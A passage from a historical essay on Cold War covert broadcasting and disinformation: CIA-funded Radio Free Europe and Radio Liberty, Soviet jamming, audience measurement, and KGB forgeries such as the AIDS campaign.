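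The evidence for specific results is weaker. The most striking example, from Delmer's memoir, is the surrender of a fort near Cherbourg in 1944. The Calais station had been claiming that a new American phosphorus shell could go through anything. The fort's commander, who was under orders to fight to the last man, offered to give up if the Americans would fire one at him. They fired an ordinary anti-tank shell at the wall, and he marched out with his garrison. Even if this account is accurate, he might have surrendered without the broadcasts, since he was surrounded and apparently looking for an honourable way to do so.

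Some evidence suggests that Allied propaganda had limited effect. In November 1944, a year after the Calais station began, Eisenhower set up a committee to find out how to break the German will to resist. Air Marshal Harris, who commanded Britain's bombers and resented lending aircraft for leaflet drops, said the leaflets had mainly supplied Europe with toilet paper. Richard Crossman, a senior figure in British wartime propaganda, came to see much of the black propaganda as a waste of time. Others have suggested, without proof, that it encouraged the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944.

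British officials planned a survey of German civilians and soldiers for May 1945 that might have settled some of these questions, but they abandoned it. Researchers did not systematically study radio audiences in hostile countries until the Cold War.

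## Broadcasting across the Iron Curtain, 1950–1989

Unlike the wartime black stations, the American stations of the Cold War broadcast for decades. The CIA secretly funded them for about twenty years, and they stayed on the air after this became public. They therefore provide evidence the wartime stations cannot about both a covert broadcaster's audience and the consequences of exposure.

### How the CIA set up the stations

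In the spring of 1948 George Kennan, the State Department's head of planning, proposed a committee of private citizens that would work closely with the government and sponsor exiles from the Soviet bloc. The Office of Policy Coordination, a covert-action office that the CIA fully absorbed in 1952, took on the job. Johnson's annotated list of declassified documents in *Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty* covers what followed. The National Committee for a Free Europe ran Radio Free Europe, which began broadcasting to Eastern Europe in July 1950. A second committee, which the office code-named Cinderella, ran Radio Liberty, which broadcast to the Soviet Union from March 1953.

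The committees had well-known Americans on their boards and a real but limited independence. An October 1949 agreement described the first committee as "autonomous", with "due regard for the source of its funds". A later memorandum, which called the CIA the "Sponsor" and the committee the "Fund", required the committee to submit its budgets for approval.

The front let the stations speak in a way that an official broadcaster could not. The Voice of America spoke for the United States, while Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty hired exiles who spoke as the democratic opposition of their own countries and concentrated on news from home. *Soviet Subversion, Disinformation and Propaganda* (Cull, Gatov et al., 2017) describes how the exiles wrote their own scripts, with no censorship before broadcast. In 1954 Józef Światło, a defector from the Polish secret police, described its torture and rigged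 elections in detail on the air. The stations hid who funded them, which makes them grey propaganda in the American classification of the time, but they used their own names and mostly did not invent their news.

A public fund-raising campaign, the Crusade for Freedom, served as the cover story for Radio Free Europe's funding. The advertising industry donated space and airtime worth an estimated $12 million to $20 million a year, but the Long Beach Independent's *Radio Free Europe's Cost* (1971) reported that the public apparently gave less than $100,000. According to tax returns for the 1969 fiscal year, Radio Free Europe cost $21.1 million and Radio Liberty cost $12.8 million.

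Radio Free Europe broadcast 74.5 hours of programmes a day in five services, from 19 hours in Czech and Slovak to seven and a half in Bulgarian. About 80 analysts studied the Eastern bloc's press and broadcasts, and 1,200 subscribers, including universities and governments, received their research. Radio Liberty broadcast in Russian around the clock and for shorter periods in other Soviet languages. The transmitters were in West Germany, Spain and Portugal.

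The State Department claimed at least 30 million listeners for Radio Free Europe in a paper printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Public Financing of Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty* (1971). If that is right, the station cost about 70 cents per listener per year, or roughly six dollars at 2023 prices, about as much as the Social Design Agency paid for two clicks on its advertisements.

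### Hungary and the limits of control

Under guidance issued in 1950, broadcasters were not to promise imminent liberation or encourage revolt. In October 1956 Hungarians rose against Soviet control, and according to Cull and colleagues, more than half the population began listening to Radio Free Europe. Some of its Hungarian staff gave the insurgents tactical advice, including how to make petrol bombs, and implied that Western military help was on its way. Soviet tanks then crushed the revolution.

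In November, Cord Meyer told the CIA's director that the broadcasts had neither incited the revolt nor promised intervention, but Meyer's own division supervised the station. The dispute is partly over whether a hint counts as a promise. The station's American chief in Munich complained that the Hungarian scripts had been growing more shrill and emotional for years. According to the CIA's files, the committee's New York office had also failed to pass some of the agency's guidance on to Munich. Keeping the station at a distance protected the CIA from blame but made it harder for the agency to stop a broadcast. American managers tightened their supervision afterwards, and when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the station reported events without urging resistance.

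### Exposure, 1967–1971

Allied governments had known for years that covert American money supported Radio Free Europe. The British Foreign Office said so in 1955, when it asked the Treasury to exempt equipment for the station's London studio from customs duty. The CIA also left traces in public records because it passed money to private organisations through foundations. According to a once-secret CIA history released by the National Archives, the agency's lawyers proposed safer methods, but the officials in charge of cover rebuffed them, apparently forgetting that tax files and a foundation library held compromising information.

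In February 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA had funded the National Student Association. Reporters then looked into other private bodies, and the press and a CBS television programme identified the Crusade for Freedom as a cover, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Selling Opinions*. A government committee recommended ending secret federal funding of educational and private voluntary organisations. The officials who oversaw covert action agreed to advance the stations a large sum to last until June 1969, and later ruled that the stations were not private voluntary organisations. Yet in 1971 the State Department argued that the stations had to keep their "private character", partly because West Germany, Spain and Portugal had licensed them as private broadcasters.

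The Nixon administration decided in late 1969 to close Radio Liberty, but reversed the decision within days of a CIA appeal. On 25 January 1971 Senator Clifford Case said publicly that the CIA paid nearly all the costs of Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, and proposed that Congress fund them openly. At a hearing in May, J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said he had learned of the CIA's role only by a "mysterious process of osmosis". He called the appeals for donations a fraud on the American public and argued that the stations had outlived their purpose. By 24 June the CIA was advising Radio Liberty to prepare for liquidation (Cushman, 1971, *Letter, R.E. Cushman, Jr., to Howland H. Sargeant*). Congress approved temporary funding at the last minute. The CIA stopped funding the stations on 30 June 1971 and stopped supervising them the following March.

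Cull and colleagues say that the 1967 exposure did not cost the stations their audience, because most listeners had long assumed that the American government was behind them. This is plausible, since Communist newspapers had been saying so for years and listeners could check much of the news against what they saw around them. But systematic surveys of Soviet listeners began only in 1970, so no one can compare the Soviet audience before and after the exposure. The secret had mainly misled American donors. Once Congress was willing to fund the stations, they no longer needed secrecy, and the programmes could continue almost unchanged. A forged letter loses its effect when exposed, because it depends on the false signature.

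Staff ran greater risks. A Prague court sentenced Fred Eidlin, a young American, to four years in prison in December 1970 for having worked at Radio Free Europe. The Czechoslovak authorities expelled him two months later.

### How jamming worked

Communist governments jammed the stations' broadcasts, but this worked only where the noise at the receiver was loud enough to drown out the speech.

Western short-wave signals reached the Soviet Union as sky waves, reflected by the upper atmosphere, and arrived weak. A small transmitter near the listener could overwhelm them with its ground wave, which travels along the earth's surface and fades quickly. According to Antentop's *Radio Jamming in the Soviet Union* (2006), local jamming stations had 10 to 20 transmitters of 1 to 20 kilowatts each, with an effective range of about 30 kilometres. They needed so many because Western broadcasters used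 several frequencies at once. Long-range jammers sent noise by sky wave to cover distant regions, but this was less reliable because the atmosphere does not reflect a given frequency equally well on every path. Around dusk, for example, a jammer in the east could lose its reflection while a broadcast from farther west still arrived through sunlit atmosphere.

The fullest official figures on Soviet jamming come from two members of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership. Ligachev and Chebrikov (1986), in *Memorandum to Central Committee from Politburo Members Ligachev and Chebrikov on Jamming*, counted 13 long-range and 81 local jamming centres with a total power of about 40,000 kilowatts. Long-range jamming covered about 30 per cent of Soviet territory. Local jamming worked within 30 kilometres of 81 cities and was much weaker beyond that. These local areas made up only about one per cent of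 the country, but they included the urban, educated people who listened most. Between 100 million and 130 million people lived in areas that the whole system covered "with varying effectiveness".

Complaints about gaps in Soviet jamming dated back to at least the 1950s. The KGB's *On the State of Jamming anti-Soviet Radio Programs of Foreign Radio Stations* (1959) listed the times and frequencies at which Western stations came in clearly in various Soviet cities.

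| Broadcaster | Periods of Soviet jamming |
|---|---|
| Voice of America | February 1948–June 1963; August 1968–1973; August 1980–May 1987 |
| BBC | April 1948–June 1963; August 1968–1973; August 1980–January 1987 |
| Deutsche Welle (West Germany) | August 1962–June 1963, selectively; August 1968–1973; August 1980–May 1987 |
| Radio Liberty | March 1953–22 November 1988, without a break |

Most of these dates come from *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (2007) by Parta, who directed Radio Liberty's audience research. Jamming stopped and started with the political climate, except for the jamming of Radio Liberty, which reported on Soviet affairs. Ligachev and Chebrikov proposed to stop jamming the Voice of America and the BBC so that the same equipment could jam Radio Liberty and three other stations more effectively.

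The United States also interfered with Soviet radio. A 1,000-kilowatt Voice of America transmitter in Bavaria broadcast on 173 kilohertz, a long-wave frequency that a 1948 convention had assigned to Radio Moscow. American officials denied that this was jamming, since the transmitter carried an intelligible programme, but independent radio experts said it was. The officials also pointed out that neither Germany nor the United States had joined the convention. They offered to switch the transmitter off if Soviet jamming ended, as they had when it stopped in the 1960s. The interference had a far smaller reach than Soviet jamming and mainly affected reception of Radio Moscow in Eastern Europe.

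### What jamming cost

Western officials often said that Moscow spent more on jamming than they spent on broadcasting, a claim the broadcasters' association AIB (2020) calls a "theory". At a 1971 hearing, the State Department estimated that jamming Radio Liberty alone cost $150 million a year, which would be nearly twelve times the station's budget, while Senator Fulbright put the ratio at six. The Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere* reports that in the late 1980s British experts estimated the total cost of jamming at $1.2 billion a year, more than all Western governments together spent on the broadcasts.

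If all 40,000 kilowatts of Soviet jamming power ran day and night at 50 per cent efficiency, the transmitters would use about 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth some $35 million at five cents each. The rest of any billion-dollar estimate has to come from staff, equipment and buildings, and outsiders could only guess at those costs. The estimates also came from governments that were defending their own broadcasting budgets. Jamming probably did cost more than broadcasting, though how much more is unknown, because the jammer needed transmitters around every large city while the broadcaster could reach them all from a few sites.

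### Clandestine stations on both sides

Both blocs also ran black stations, which disguised who was behind them. On 1 May 1954 the Voice of Liberation began broadcasting to Guatemalans, claiming to be in a rebel camp in the country's jungle. The CIA had created it to help overthrow President Jacobo Árbenz. Guatemalan exiles recorded the programmes in Miami, and a transmitter outside Guatemala sent them out. The government's station happened to be off the air for about three weeks while engineers replaced its antenna, so the new station had less competition.

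On 18 June the exile officer Carlos Castillo Armas crossed the border with fewer than 500 men. The station reported a much larger force and invented battles. Árbenz resigned nine days later, after his army refused to fight for him. Many accounts credit the station with his fall, but army officers also had reason to fear that American troops would follow if they defeated Castillo Armas, and CIA aircraft were attacking the capital. Nobody can separate the effect of the broadcasts from the effects of these pressures. The station's disguise needed to last only eight weeks, so the CIA did not have to build credibility over years, as Radio Free Europe did.

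From 1959 the Soviet Union ran a clandestine station, the National Voice of Iran, which broadcast in Persian and Azeri from the Soviet side of the border while claiming to speak for Iranian patriots. The station proved useful to Moscow after Iranian militants seized the American embassy in November 1979. In official statements, the Soviet Union acknowledged that diplomats were entitled to protection, while the station encouraged hostility to the United States. American officials publicly identified the station as Soviet, but they could not silence a transmitter on Soviet territory, and Moscow could still deny the connection, though it was obvious to specialists. The station stayed on the air for several more years.

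In its 1971 paper, the State Department listed twelve countries or areas, from Portugal to South Vietnam, that clandestine stations of the Soviet Union or its allies were targeting. The department was arguing for Radio Free Europe's funding at the time, and its list left out American clandestine stations.

### Counting a hidden audience

Western researchers could not survey people inside the Soviet Union, so they questioned Soviet citizens who travelled abroad. At the 1958 Brussels World's Fair, Radio Liberty's researchers contacted more than 300 and found 65 listeners. *SAAOR Survey Methodology* (Parta, 2007) describes the later system used by the station's Soviet Area Audience and Opinion Research unit (SAAOR). From 1970, independent institutes did the interviewing. Many travellers were nervous or under group supervision, so interviewers brought up radio in a general conversation about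 the media and filled in the questionnaire afterwards. They did not know which station wanted the answers. The unit collected more than 50,000 interviews between 1972 and 1990.

The Soviet authorities screened citizens for loyalty before letting them travel abroad. About a quarter of the travellers interviewed belonged to the Communist Party, compared with 9 per cent of Soviet adults. To correct for such differences, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Ithiel de Sola Pool divided the Soviet population into groups by age, education, sex, region, Party membership, and urban or rural residence. The full model had 480 groups. The researchers estimated the share of listeners in each group and weighted it by the group's real size (Parta, 2007, *The MIT Mass Media Computer Simulation Methodology*). Where a group had too few interviews, an algorithm estimated its share from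 the totals for broader categories.

Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of the travellers are educated city people, 40 per cent of whom listen, and that 10 per cent of the other travellers listen. The raw average is 34 per cent. If educated city people make up only a quarter of the population, the corrected figure is 17.5 per cent. The method cannot correct for differences within a group, however. A screened traveller from Kiev may have different listening habits from a neighbour of the same age and education who never received permission to leave.

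The researchers measured weekly reach, the percentage of adults who heard a station at least once in an average week. For all Western stations together, it was about 25 per cent through most of the 1980s. The Voice of America reached around 15 per cent, Radio Liberty and the BBC between 5 and 10, and Deutsche Welle between 2 and 5. Jamming reduced the time people spent listening more than it reduced the number of listeners. In a survey from the early 1980s, 51 per cent of listeners said they tuned in less often than before August 1980. When the jamming of Radio Liberty ended, its weekly reach rose from 10 per cent in 1988 to 16.8 per cent in the second half of 1989. Most of the gain came from listeners to other Western stations, and 1989 was also a year of political upheaval.

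The Soviet Academy of Sciences' Institute of Sociology surveyed 6,365 people in six cities around 1980 and found that 27 per cent listened weekly. Parta (2007), in *Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives of the Institute*, concludes that this agrees closely with the traveller estimates of 20 to 26 per cent for 1979 to 1981. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the Soviet survey covered only city dwellers, while the traveller estimates covered the whole country and showed educated city people listening at about twice the national rate. Either the traveller method overstated listening in the cities or some people hid their listening from Soviet interviewers. Both surveys still imply an audience of tens of millions.

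About 69 per cent of the listeners in the Soviet survey mentioned music and entertainment as a reason for listening, compared with 20 per cent of the travellers. Parta attributes much of the difference to the shortage of young people among the travellers.

None of these figures shows that the broadcasts changed anyone's mind. The people most critical of the Soviet system listened most, but they may have been critical already. Parta (2007), in *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR*, accepts that correlations do not prove causation and that before the late 1980s the stations may have done little more than reinforce the views of existing critics. The effect on Soviet broadcasting is easier to see. The authorities made their own news faster and livelier, launching the radio station Mayak in 1964 and the television bulletin *Vremya* in 1968, and a Party journal warned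 in 1965 that foreign propaganda had to be actively countered.

### What radio did where researchers could measure it

To learn whether broadcasts change behaviour, researchers need people who could hear a station and similar people who could not, for reasons unrelated to their politics. Terrain sometimes provides this. Two villages may lie the same distance from a transmitter, but a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. Economists can calculate the signal that reaches each village and the signal it would receive over flat ground, then estimate:

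outcome = a + b × (actual signal) + c × (flat-ground signal) + d × (other characteristics) + error

Including the flat-ground signal removes the effect of being near the transmitter, so b reflects only differences in signal caused by hills and other obstacles. The estimate is causal only if those obstacles do not affect politics in some other way, for example by cutting a village off from trade. Researchers can test this by checking whether the signal is correlated with votes cast before the broadcasts began.

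*Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) used terrain in this way to study Croatian villages near the Serbian border, more than a decade after the two countries' war. Many Croats listened to Serbian public radio when they could receive it, mostly for its non-political programmes. Villages with reception voted more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties and had more anti-Serb graffiti. In a laboratory experiment, exposure to the station also increased hostility towards Serbs. The broadcasts were meant for listeners in Serbia, and their political effect in Croatia was contrary to Serbia's interests.

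In Germany, whether radio helped or hurt the Nazis depended on who controlled the stations. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with stronger and weaker reception over several elections. While the Weimar government controlled political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could receive radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations, and by the election of 5 March the effect had reversed. Radio later increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had historically been strong, but reduced them where it had been weak.

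*War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) used sunspot activity instead of terrain to estimate the effect of BBC broadcasts in occupied Italy. Solar activity changes how well the upper atmosphere reflects sky waves, so the BBC's signal improved and worsened from month to month for reasons unrelated to the war. Better reception led to substantially more resistance activity and political violence. The paper found that the BBC helped coordinate people who were already willing to fight, but had no lasting effect on the wider population's attitude to the regime. This fits the possibility that Radio Liberty mainly sustained existing critics.

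In all three studies, listeners knew who was broadcasting. Croats knew they were listening to Serbs, and that knowledge may have caused much of the backlash. A Serbian station posing as a Croatian one might have avoided the backlash, or might have provoked a stronger one if listeners had found out. The Italian result depended on trust, since partisans had to believe a message came from an ally before acting on it. Researchers could study disguised stations with the same methods, because hills and sunspots affect their signals too, but they would also need to know how many listeners believed the disguise.

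## Forgeries and planted stories in the Cold War

Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty reached their audiences directly. The Soviet bloc's intelligence services had clandestine transmitters, but in countries with a free press they worked mostly through print, trying to place forged documents and invented stories in newspapers that readers did not connect with Moscow. Freelance forgers had done this for paying clients between the wars, but during the Cold War it became the routine work of permanent departments.

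### Service A and its partners

The KGB created a disinformation department in 1959. Under Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB from 1967 to 1982 and then led the Soviet Union, it became Service A of the First Chief Directorate, the foreign intelligence arm. According to *What's Old Is New Again*, Service A had about 50 officers at headquarters outside Moscow in 1975 and about 80 in 1985. It could also call on the rest of foreign intelligence. In April 1982 Andropov ordered all of the directorate's roughly 15,000 officers to take part in active measures, whatever their usual work. Political officers abroad had instructions to spend about a quarter of their time on this work.

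Ideas usually came from the residencies, the KGB's offices in foreign capitals, whose officers knew the local disputes. KGB headquarters and the Communist Party's International and Propaganda Departments had to approve each proposal. Service A then wrote the story or made the document, and officers looked for an obscure foreign publication to print it. Soviet media could then quote that publication, and Western journalists might pick up the story without knowing where it came from.

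Officers disagreed about how much truth a story needed. Bittman, the Czechoslovak defector, built his stories on existing quarrels and aimed them at undecided people, because committed believers would not change their minds. Laszlo Szabo, who defected from the Hungarian service in 1965, said the head of his disinformation section preferred stories with some basis in fact but told him that truth did not matter if the idea was good. The section would make a story look true, place it in a small newspaper and then get it republished widely.

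Szabo told the US Senate that Soviet advisers had access to everything in the Hungarian service. The Czechoslovak and East German services were even closer partners. East Germany's foreign intelligence arm, the HVA, belonged to the Stasi and had its own active measures section, Department X. In 1968 the Czechoslovaks and East Germans published *Who's Who in the CIA*, a directory of supposed American agents. Bittman, who helped write it, said that about half the people listed were CIA officers and the rest were ordinary officials. In 1970 Tupamaro guerrillas in Uruguay killed Daniel Mitrione, an American aid official who had never worked for the CIA, and cited the book as justification (Schoen and Lamb, *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications*, 2012). Bittman apologised publicly in 1980.

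### One forged letter

The best-documented forgery of the 1980s began with a genuine letter by an official of the United States Information Agency (USIA), which ran American information programmes abroad. The Americans put a unique mark on one copy and let a Czechoslovak diplomat have it.

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, Soviet officials accused the West of exploiting the accident to discredit their country. In August, a forged letter to Senator David Durenberger surfaced in Washington. It outlined a U.S. Information Agency plan to have contacts in the European media spread reports of 2,000 to 3,000 deaths, which, if real, would have proved the Soviet accusation. The forger had kept the letterhead and signature block of a genuine letter, copied a mark on it, and replaced the rest. The *Washington Post* reported that the letter was fake on 19 August, and a diplomat later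 admitted that he had sent his copy of the genuine letter to Prague. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) describes the case in its examination of six recent forgeries.

This forgery failed even though its letterhead and signature were real. Forgers of official documents need genuine ones to copy, and the owners of the originals can sometimes work out who had access to them. The State Department traced only this forgery directly to the Soviet bloc. It attributed others on weaker evidence, such as their resemblance to earlier fakes, defectors' testimony and the eagerness of Soviet media to repeat them.

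### What gave forgeries away

The errors in other documents are of several kinds. The table gives the remaining five from the State Department's list and one earlier case from Schoen and Lamb.

| Forgery | What it seemed to show | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Embassy cables from Rome, 1983 | American misconduct over the 1981 attempt to kill Pope John Paul II | Technical mistakes, and a spelling of "Brasilia" that suggested a translation from Russian |
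| National Security Council paper, printed in part by a Nigerian weekly, June 1986 | A plan for "strategic domination" over the Soviet Union | No classification markings on pages that would have been highly secret |
| Speech by Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, given to a West German journalist in 1986 | Missile defence as a means of threatening a first strike | No markings, an abnormal format, and "prevalence" where the writer meant "superiority"; the meeting never took place |
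| Zairian intelligence memorandum, in the magazine *African Concord*, April 1987 | American links to training camps for rebels from five African countries | A name that the Zairian agency had dropped in 1983, and a signatory who was in Moscow on the date of signing |
| State Department cable, in a Greek daily, April 1987 | American foreknowledge of the Turkish Cypriots' declaration of independence | Only the text appeared, never a copy of the document |
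| Memorandum from President Reagan, sent anonymously to officials in a Latin American country | A permanent force for intervention in Latin America | Errors of syntax and format under a copy of Reagan's real signature |

A writer with better English would have avoided "prevalence". Avoiding the other mistakes required knowledge that outsiders could not easily get, such as the current numbering of cables or the new name of a foreign agency, and forgers working from old documents reproduced old conventions.

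Ordinary readers could not have noticed most of these errors, and the State Department admitted that the Reagan memorandum could look credible to anyone but an expert. A forger's mistakes therefore mattered mainly once the document reached someone who knew the real paperwork. The West German journalist asked American officials about the Weinberger speech, and the American ambassador exposed it in a newspaper interview. The Zairian memorandum appeared in a magazine before any such check. Some forgeries were never checked because the forger sent them privately to one foreign official and the supposed author did not learn of them.

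One of the best-known forgeries was a US Army field manual, supposedly from 1970 and signed by General William Westmoreland, that told American troops abroad to provoke left-wing groups into terrorism so that governments would crack down on them. It had an obvious flaw, which *Newsweek* pointed out in an article kept in the CIA's files as *Newsweek Article Entitled "The Soviets' Dirty-Tricks Squad" of 23 November 1981* (1981). The manual was marked top secret, and real field manuals never are. European newspapers still publicised it after the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group, kidnapped and killed the former prime minister Aldo Moro in 1978. According to U.S. News & World Report's *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (1980), which summarises a CIA study, Soviet media hinted at an American role within days but had little success without proof. Two Madrid newspapers then printed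 an article that presented the manual as the proof, written by a Communist whom the CIA linked to Soviet and Cuban intelligence. Papers elsewhere in Europe, especially in Italy, reprinted extracts.

### What forgery cost

In February 1980, the CIA told Congress that the Soviet Union spent an estimated $3 billion a year on propaganda and covert operations. Service A, which had 50 full-time staff, accounted for $50 million of this, or less than 2 per cent. "Special campaigns" in 1979, which combined open propaganda with covert operations to separate the United States from its friends, took at least $200 million, or nearly 7 per cent. Over 90 per cent went to other activities, including the news agency Tass, foreign broadcasting and front organisations, and much of this work was openly Soviet.

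Those open outlets were useful to the forgers. Tass had bureaus in 66 developing countries, and Novosti, a second Soviet agency, had them in 47. Many newspapers in Africa, Asia and Latin America could not afford Western satellite news but had contracts with Soviet-bloc agencies. Once a small paper had printed a planted story, Tass could cite the paper and send the story around the world. The estimate supports the idea that distribution cost more than production in Soviet influence work, although most of the outlets would have existed without forgeries.

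The figures are rough. The CIA thought the KGB made four or five major forgeries of official American documents a year. At five a year, a $50 million budget comes to $10 million per forgery, far more than ink, paper and writers would cost, so either Service A's budget also covered other work or the estimate was too high. The estimate also works out to exactly a million dollars per employee, which looks like a guess. The CIA released the study while Congress was debating whether to give the agency more freedom for covert operations, so it had a reason to make the Soviet effort look large. The *Newsweek* article does not independently confirm the numbers, because a CIA security memorandum found that it relied almost entirely on the same hearings. The proportions are more reliable than the amounts. Even if Service A's true cost was twice the CIA's estimate, it would have been only about 3 per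 cent of the total.

### The AIDS campaign

On 17 July 1983 the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, which often printed material from the KGB, published a letter under the headline "AIDS May Invade India". The anonymous writer, supposedly a well-known American scientist and anthropologist, claimed that the Pentagon had developed the disease while working on biological weapons at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland. The writer added that the Americans were running similar experiments in neighbouring Pakistan, so the disease might soon reach India. The cause of AIDS was still uncertain, and many people feared the disease.

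The story went almost unused for two years, until the KGB revived it after an American report of February 1985 accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme in breach of a 1972 treaty. On 7 September 1985 the KGB sent a telegram to Bulgaria's security service, asking for help with a series of measures to persuade foreigners that AIDS came from American weapons experiments that had "spun out of control". The telegram cited reports in the Indian press as facts, so the KGB was presenting an allied service with its own letter as independent evidence. Christopher Nehring found the telegram in the Bulgarian archives, and he and Douglas Selvage published it in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*.

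The Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* publicly revived the accusation on 30 October 1985 by printing Valentin Zapevalov's "Panic in the West". Zapevalov called *Patriot* a respected newspaper but omitted the letter's date and the fact that its author was anonymous, so the accusation looked new. American diplomats in New Delhi asked *Patriot*'s editor about the letter, and he said he could not remember printing anything like it. The Soviet embassy in Bangladesh then supplied the month and year.

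Many Africans resented the view that AIDS had begun on their continent because they felt the West was blaming them for it. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) describes how the KGB exploited this resentment by offering them another origin. In 1986, Jakob Segal, a retired East Berlin biophysicist, and his wife Lilli presented the accusation as a scientific theory, arguing that scientists at Fort Detrick had made the virus in 1977 by combining visna, a sheep virus, with a human leukaemia virus. Their study circulated as a brochure at that summer's Non-Aligned Movement summit in Harare, Zimbabwe, and Soviet-bloc media repeatedly described Segal as French.

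Scientists could tell at the time that Segal's theory was wrong. Nobody had cloned either of HIV's supposed parent viruses before 1983, so nobody could have spliced them in 1977, and researchers had found HIV antibodies in an African blood sample from 1956. When a reporter asked Viktor Zhdanov, the leading Soviet AIDS expert, in June 1986 whether the Americans had made the virus, he dismissed the idea by suggesting that perhaps the Martians had made it.

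### How the story travelled

The U.S. State Department traced one successful case of laundering. On 26 October 1986 the *Sunday Express* in London printed an interview with Segal, and within two weeks *The Times* and the *Sunday Telegraph* had refuted him. A Spanish magazine still published extracts from the interview on 14 November, and a journalist on the Argentine daily *Diario Popular* copied them for an article on 1 February 1987. Around 7 February Tass reported the Argentine article as though it were the origin of the claim. The same day, a Nigerian newspaper printed the Tass item with a Buenos Aires dateline, and Sudan's news agency summarised it. *Diario Popular* also retracted its article that day, but the Nigerian paper's readers had no reason to know about the retraction.

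The KGB did not have to arrange most of these steps. In a memorandum to the Bulgarians, it boasted that the *Sunday Express* and other "bourgeois papers" had taken up the story "without our pushing", according to the Russian HIV site spid.center. Other placements needed more help. The Indian weekly *Blitz*, which a Soviet defector had named as an outlet for planted stories as early as 1959, interviewed Segal in February 1987. The interview appeared in a Nairobi newspaper in June and a Senegalese monthly in July, without a byline or date, so readers could mistake it for a new one. A Nairobi press service linked to African churches had supplied the interview to both.

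Soviet media repeated the accusation at least 32 times in the first half of 1987 and added local variations. Radio Moscow warned Kenyans about American sailors visiting Mombasa, and Tass reported that American troops were spreading the disease in South Korea. In May a leaflet offered members of an invented Berlin friendship group free AIDS tests at the US Army hospital. A forged press release from the city's government then claimed that the hospital was too full of infected Americans to treat civilians. The forger wrote "West Berlin" as one word, which was the East German spelling.

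Schoen and Lamb put the total spread at more than 80 countries and 30 languages in 1987 alone. That is an unusually wide reach for a covert operation, but the figure counts publications and broadcasts, so a short item printed without comment counts as much as a front-page story. Nobody surveyed readers in most of these countries.

### The East German part and the operation's name

Films and news reports usually call the campaign Operation Infektion, but Selvage and Nehring did not find that name in the East German or Bulgarian files. It comes from Günter Bohnsack, a former officer of Department X whose office did not work directly on the campaign. The Stasi registered its operation as "Denver" on 17 July 1986. That is the correct name for the East German operation, which began almost a year after the KGB had asked the Bulgarians for help. Kramer (2020), in *Lessons From Operation “Denver,”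 the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, an interview with Selvage, also treats the KGB as the originator.

In a plan of September 1986, Department X offered the Bulgarians a "scientific study" that would prove the American origin of AIDS, and later discussions show that this meant the Segals' work. The department's deputy director hinted that his service had helped to photocopy and distribute the Harare brochure. The Stasi listed one or both of the Segals as "contact persons" under the code name "Diagnosis", a category that could include people who did not know they were dealing with the Stasi. Jakob Segal had dealt with both the Stasi and the KGB before, and he probably guessed. He always said that he had begun his research on his own initiative in 1985, but the deputy director told the Bulgarians that the service had drawn him to the subject. About 90 per cent of the HVA's files,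 including the dossier on Denver, disappeared in 1989 and 1990, so we may never know which account is true.

### The Soviet retreat

The American ambassador in Moscow wrote protest letters to two Soviet newspapers, which neither printed nor answered them. Embassies elsewhere had more success by approaching editors directly. Many of the editors had not known that the story came from Communist media, and several printed retractions. Morocco's Communist daily ran a full refutation 16 days after carrying the accusation. In April 1987 American health officials told a Soviet delegation in Washington that the two countries could not work together on AIDS research while the campaign continued.

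That October Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, met Secretary of State George Shultz in Moscow and held up a heavily underlined copy of *Soviet Influence Activities*. He complained that it nourished hatred of his country. Shultz, who had not read it, refused to apologise and called the Soviet AIDS stories "bum dope". On 30 October the Soviet Union promised to disavow the accusation, and the next month its scientists disavowed it in official media. In 1992 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the KGB's successor, acknowledged the KGB's role.

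Schoen and Lamb credit the report with much of this result. Gorbachev's anger suggests that it embarrassed him, but other pressures pushed toward the same result. He wanted better relations with Washington, and Soviet doctors were recording AIDS cases in their own country, mostly among foreigners, and had reason to want American research. The campaign had also become awkward at home because officials were trying to teach the public how people really caught the disease.

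### Western forgeries, leaflets and books

American and British services also forged documents, and *What's Old Is New Again* describes several cases of such deception. The CIA forged papers before the Italian election of 1948 to make socialist candidates look like Communists. Britain's foreign intelligence service sabotaged boats that carried Jewish refugees to Palestine, then forged documents in which an invented pro-Soviet Arab group claimed responsibility. A CIA team made a sex film with a double of Indonesia's President Sukarno in a failed attempt to blackmail him. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the CIA planted newspaper stories that bore the Soviet military seal and announced "invasion day celebrations" at Soviet embassies across the Middle East.

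Censorship kept Western services from planting stories in the Soviet bloc's newspapers, as the KGB could hope to do in Madrid or Lagos, so they had to get their material to readers themselves. In West Berlin, the CIA funded the Fighting Group against Inhumanity, an anti-Communist organisation whose couriers took leaflets into East Germany and whose forgers produced false official papers to disrupt its economy. East German courts sent many of its helpers to prison and had some executed. Between 1951 and 1956, Radio Free Europe's parent committee released balloons from West Germany that dropped hundreds of millions of leaflets over Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, though the wind carried some elsewhere. From 1956 the CIA also paid for Western books, which publishers and private organisations posted to readers in Eastern Europe or handed to Soviet visitors.

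These books had real authors and usually contained nothing false. Only their funding was secret, so they were grey propaganda at most, while the forged papers in East Germany were as clearly black propaganda as anything from Service A. *What's Old Is New Again* argues that no Western service ran anything as reckless as the AIDS campaign, and the surviving record supports this. It also argues that Western influence operations mostly supported particular covert actions. That describes the forgeries better than the balloons and books, which went to whole populations for years.

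### Defectors and the Working Group

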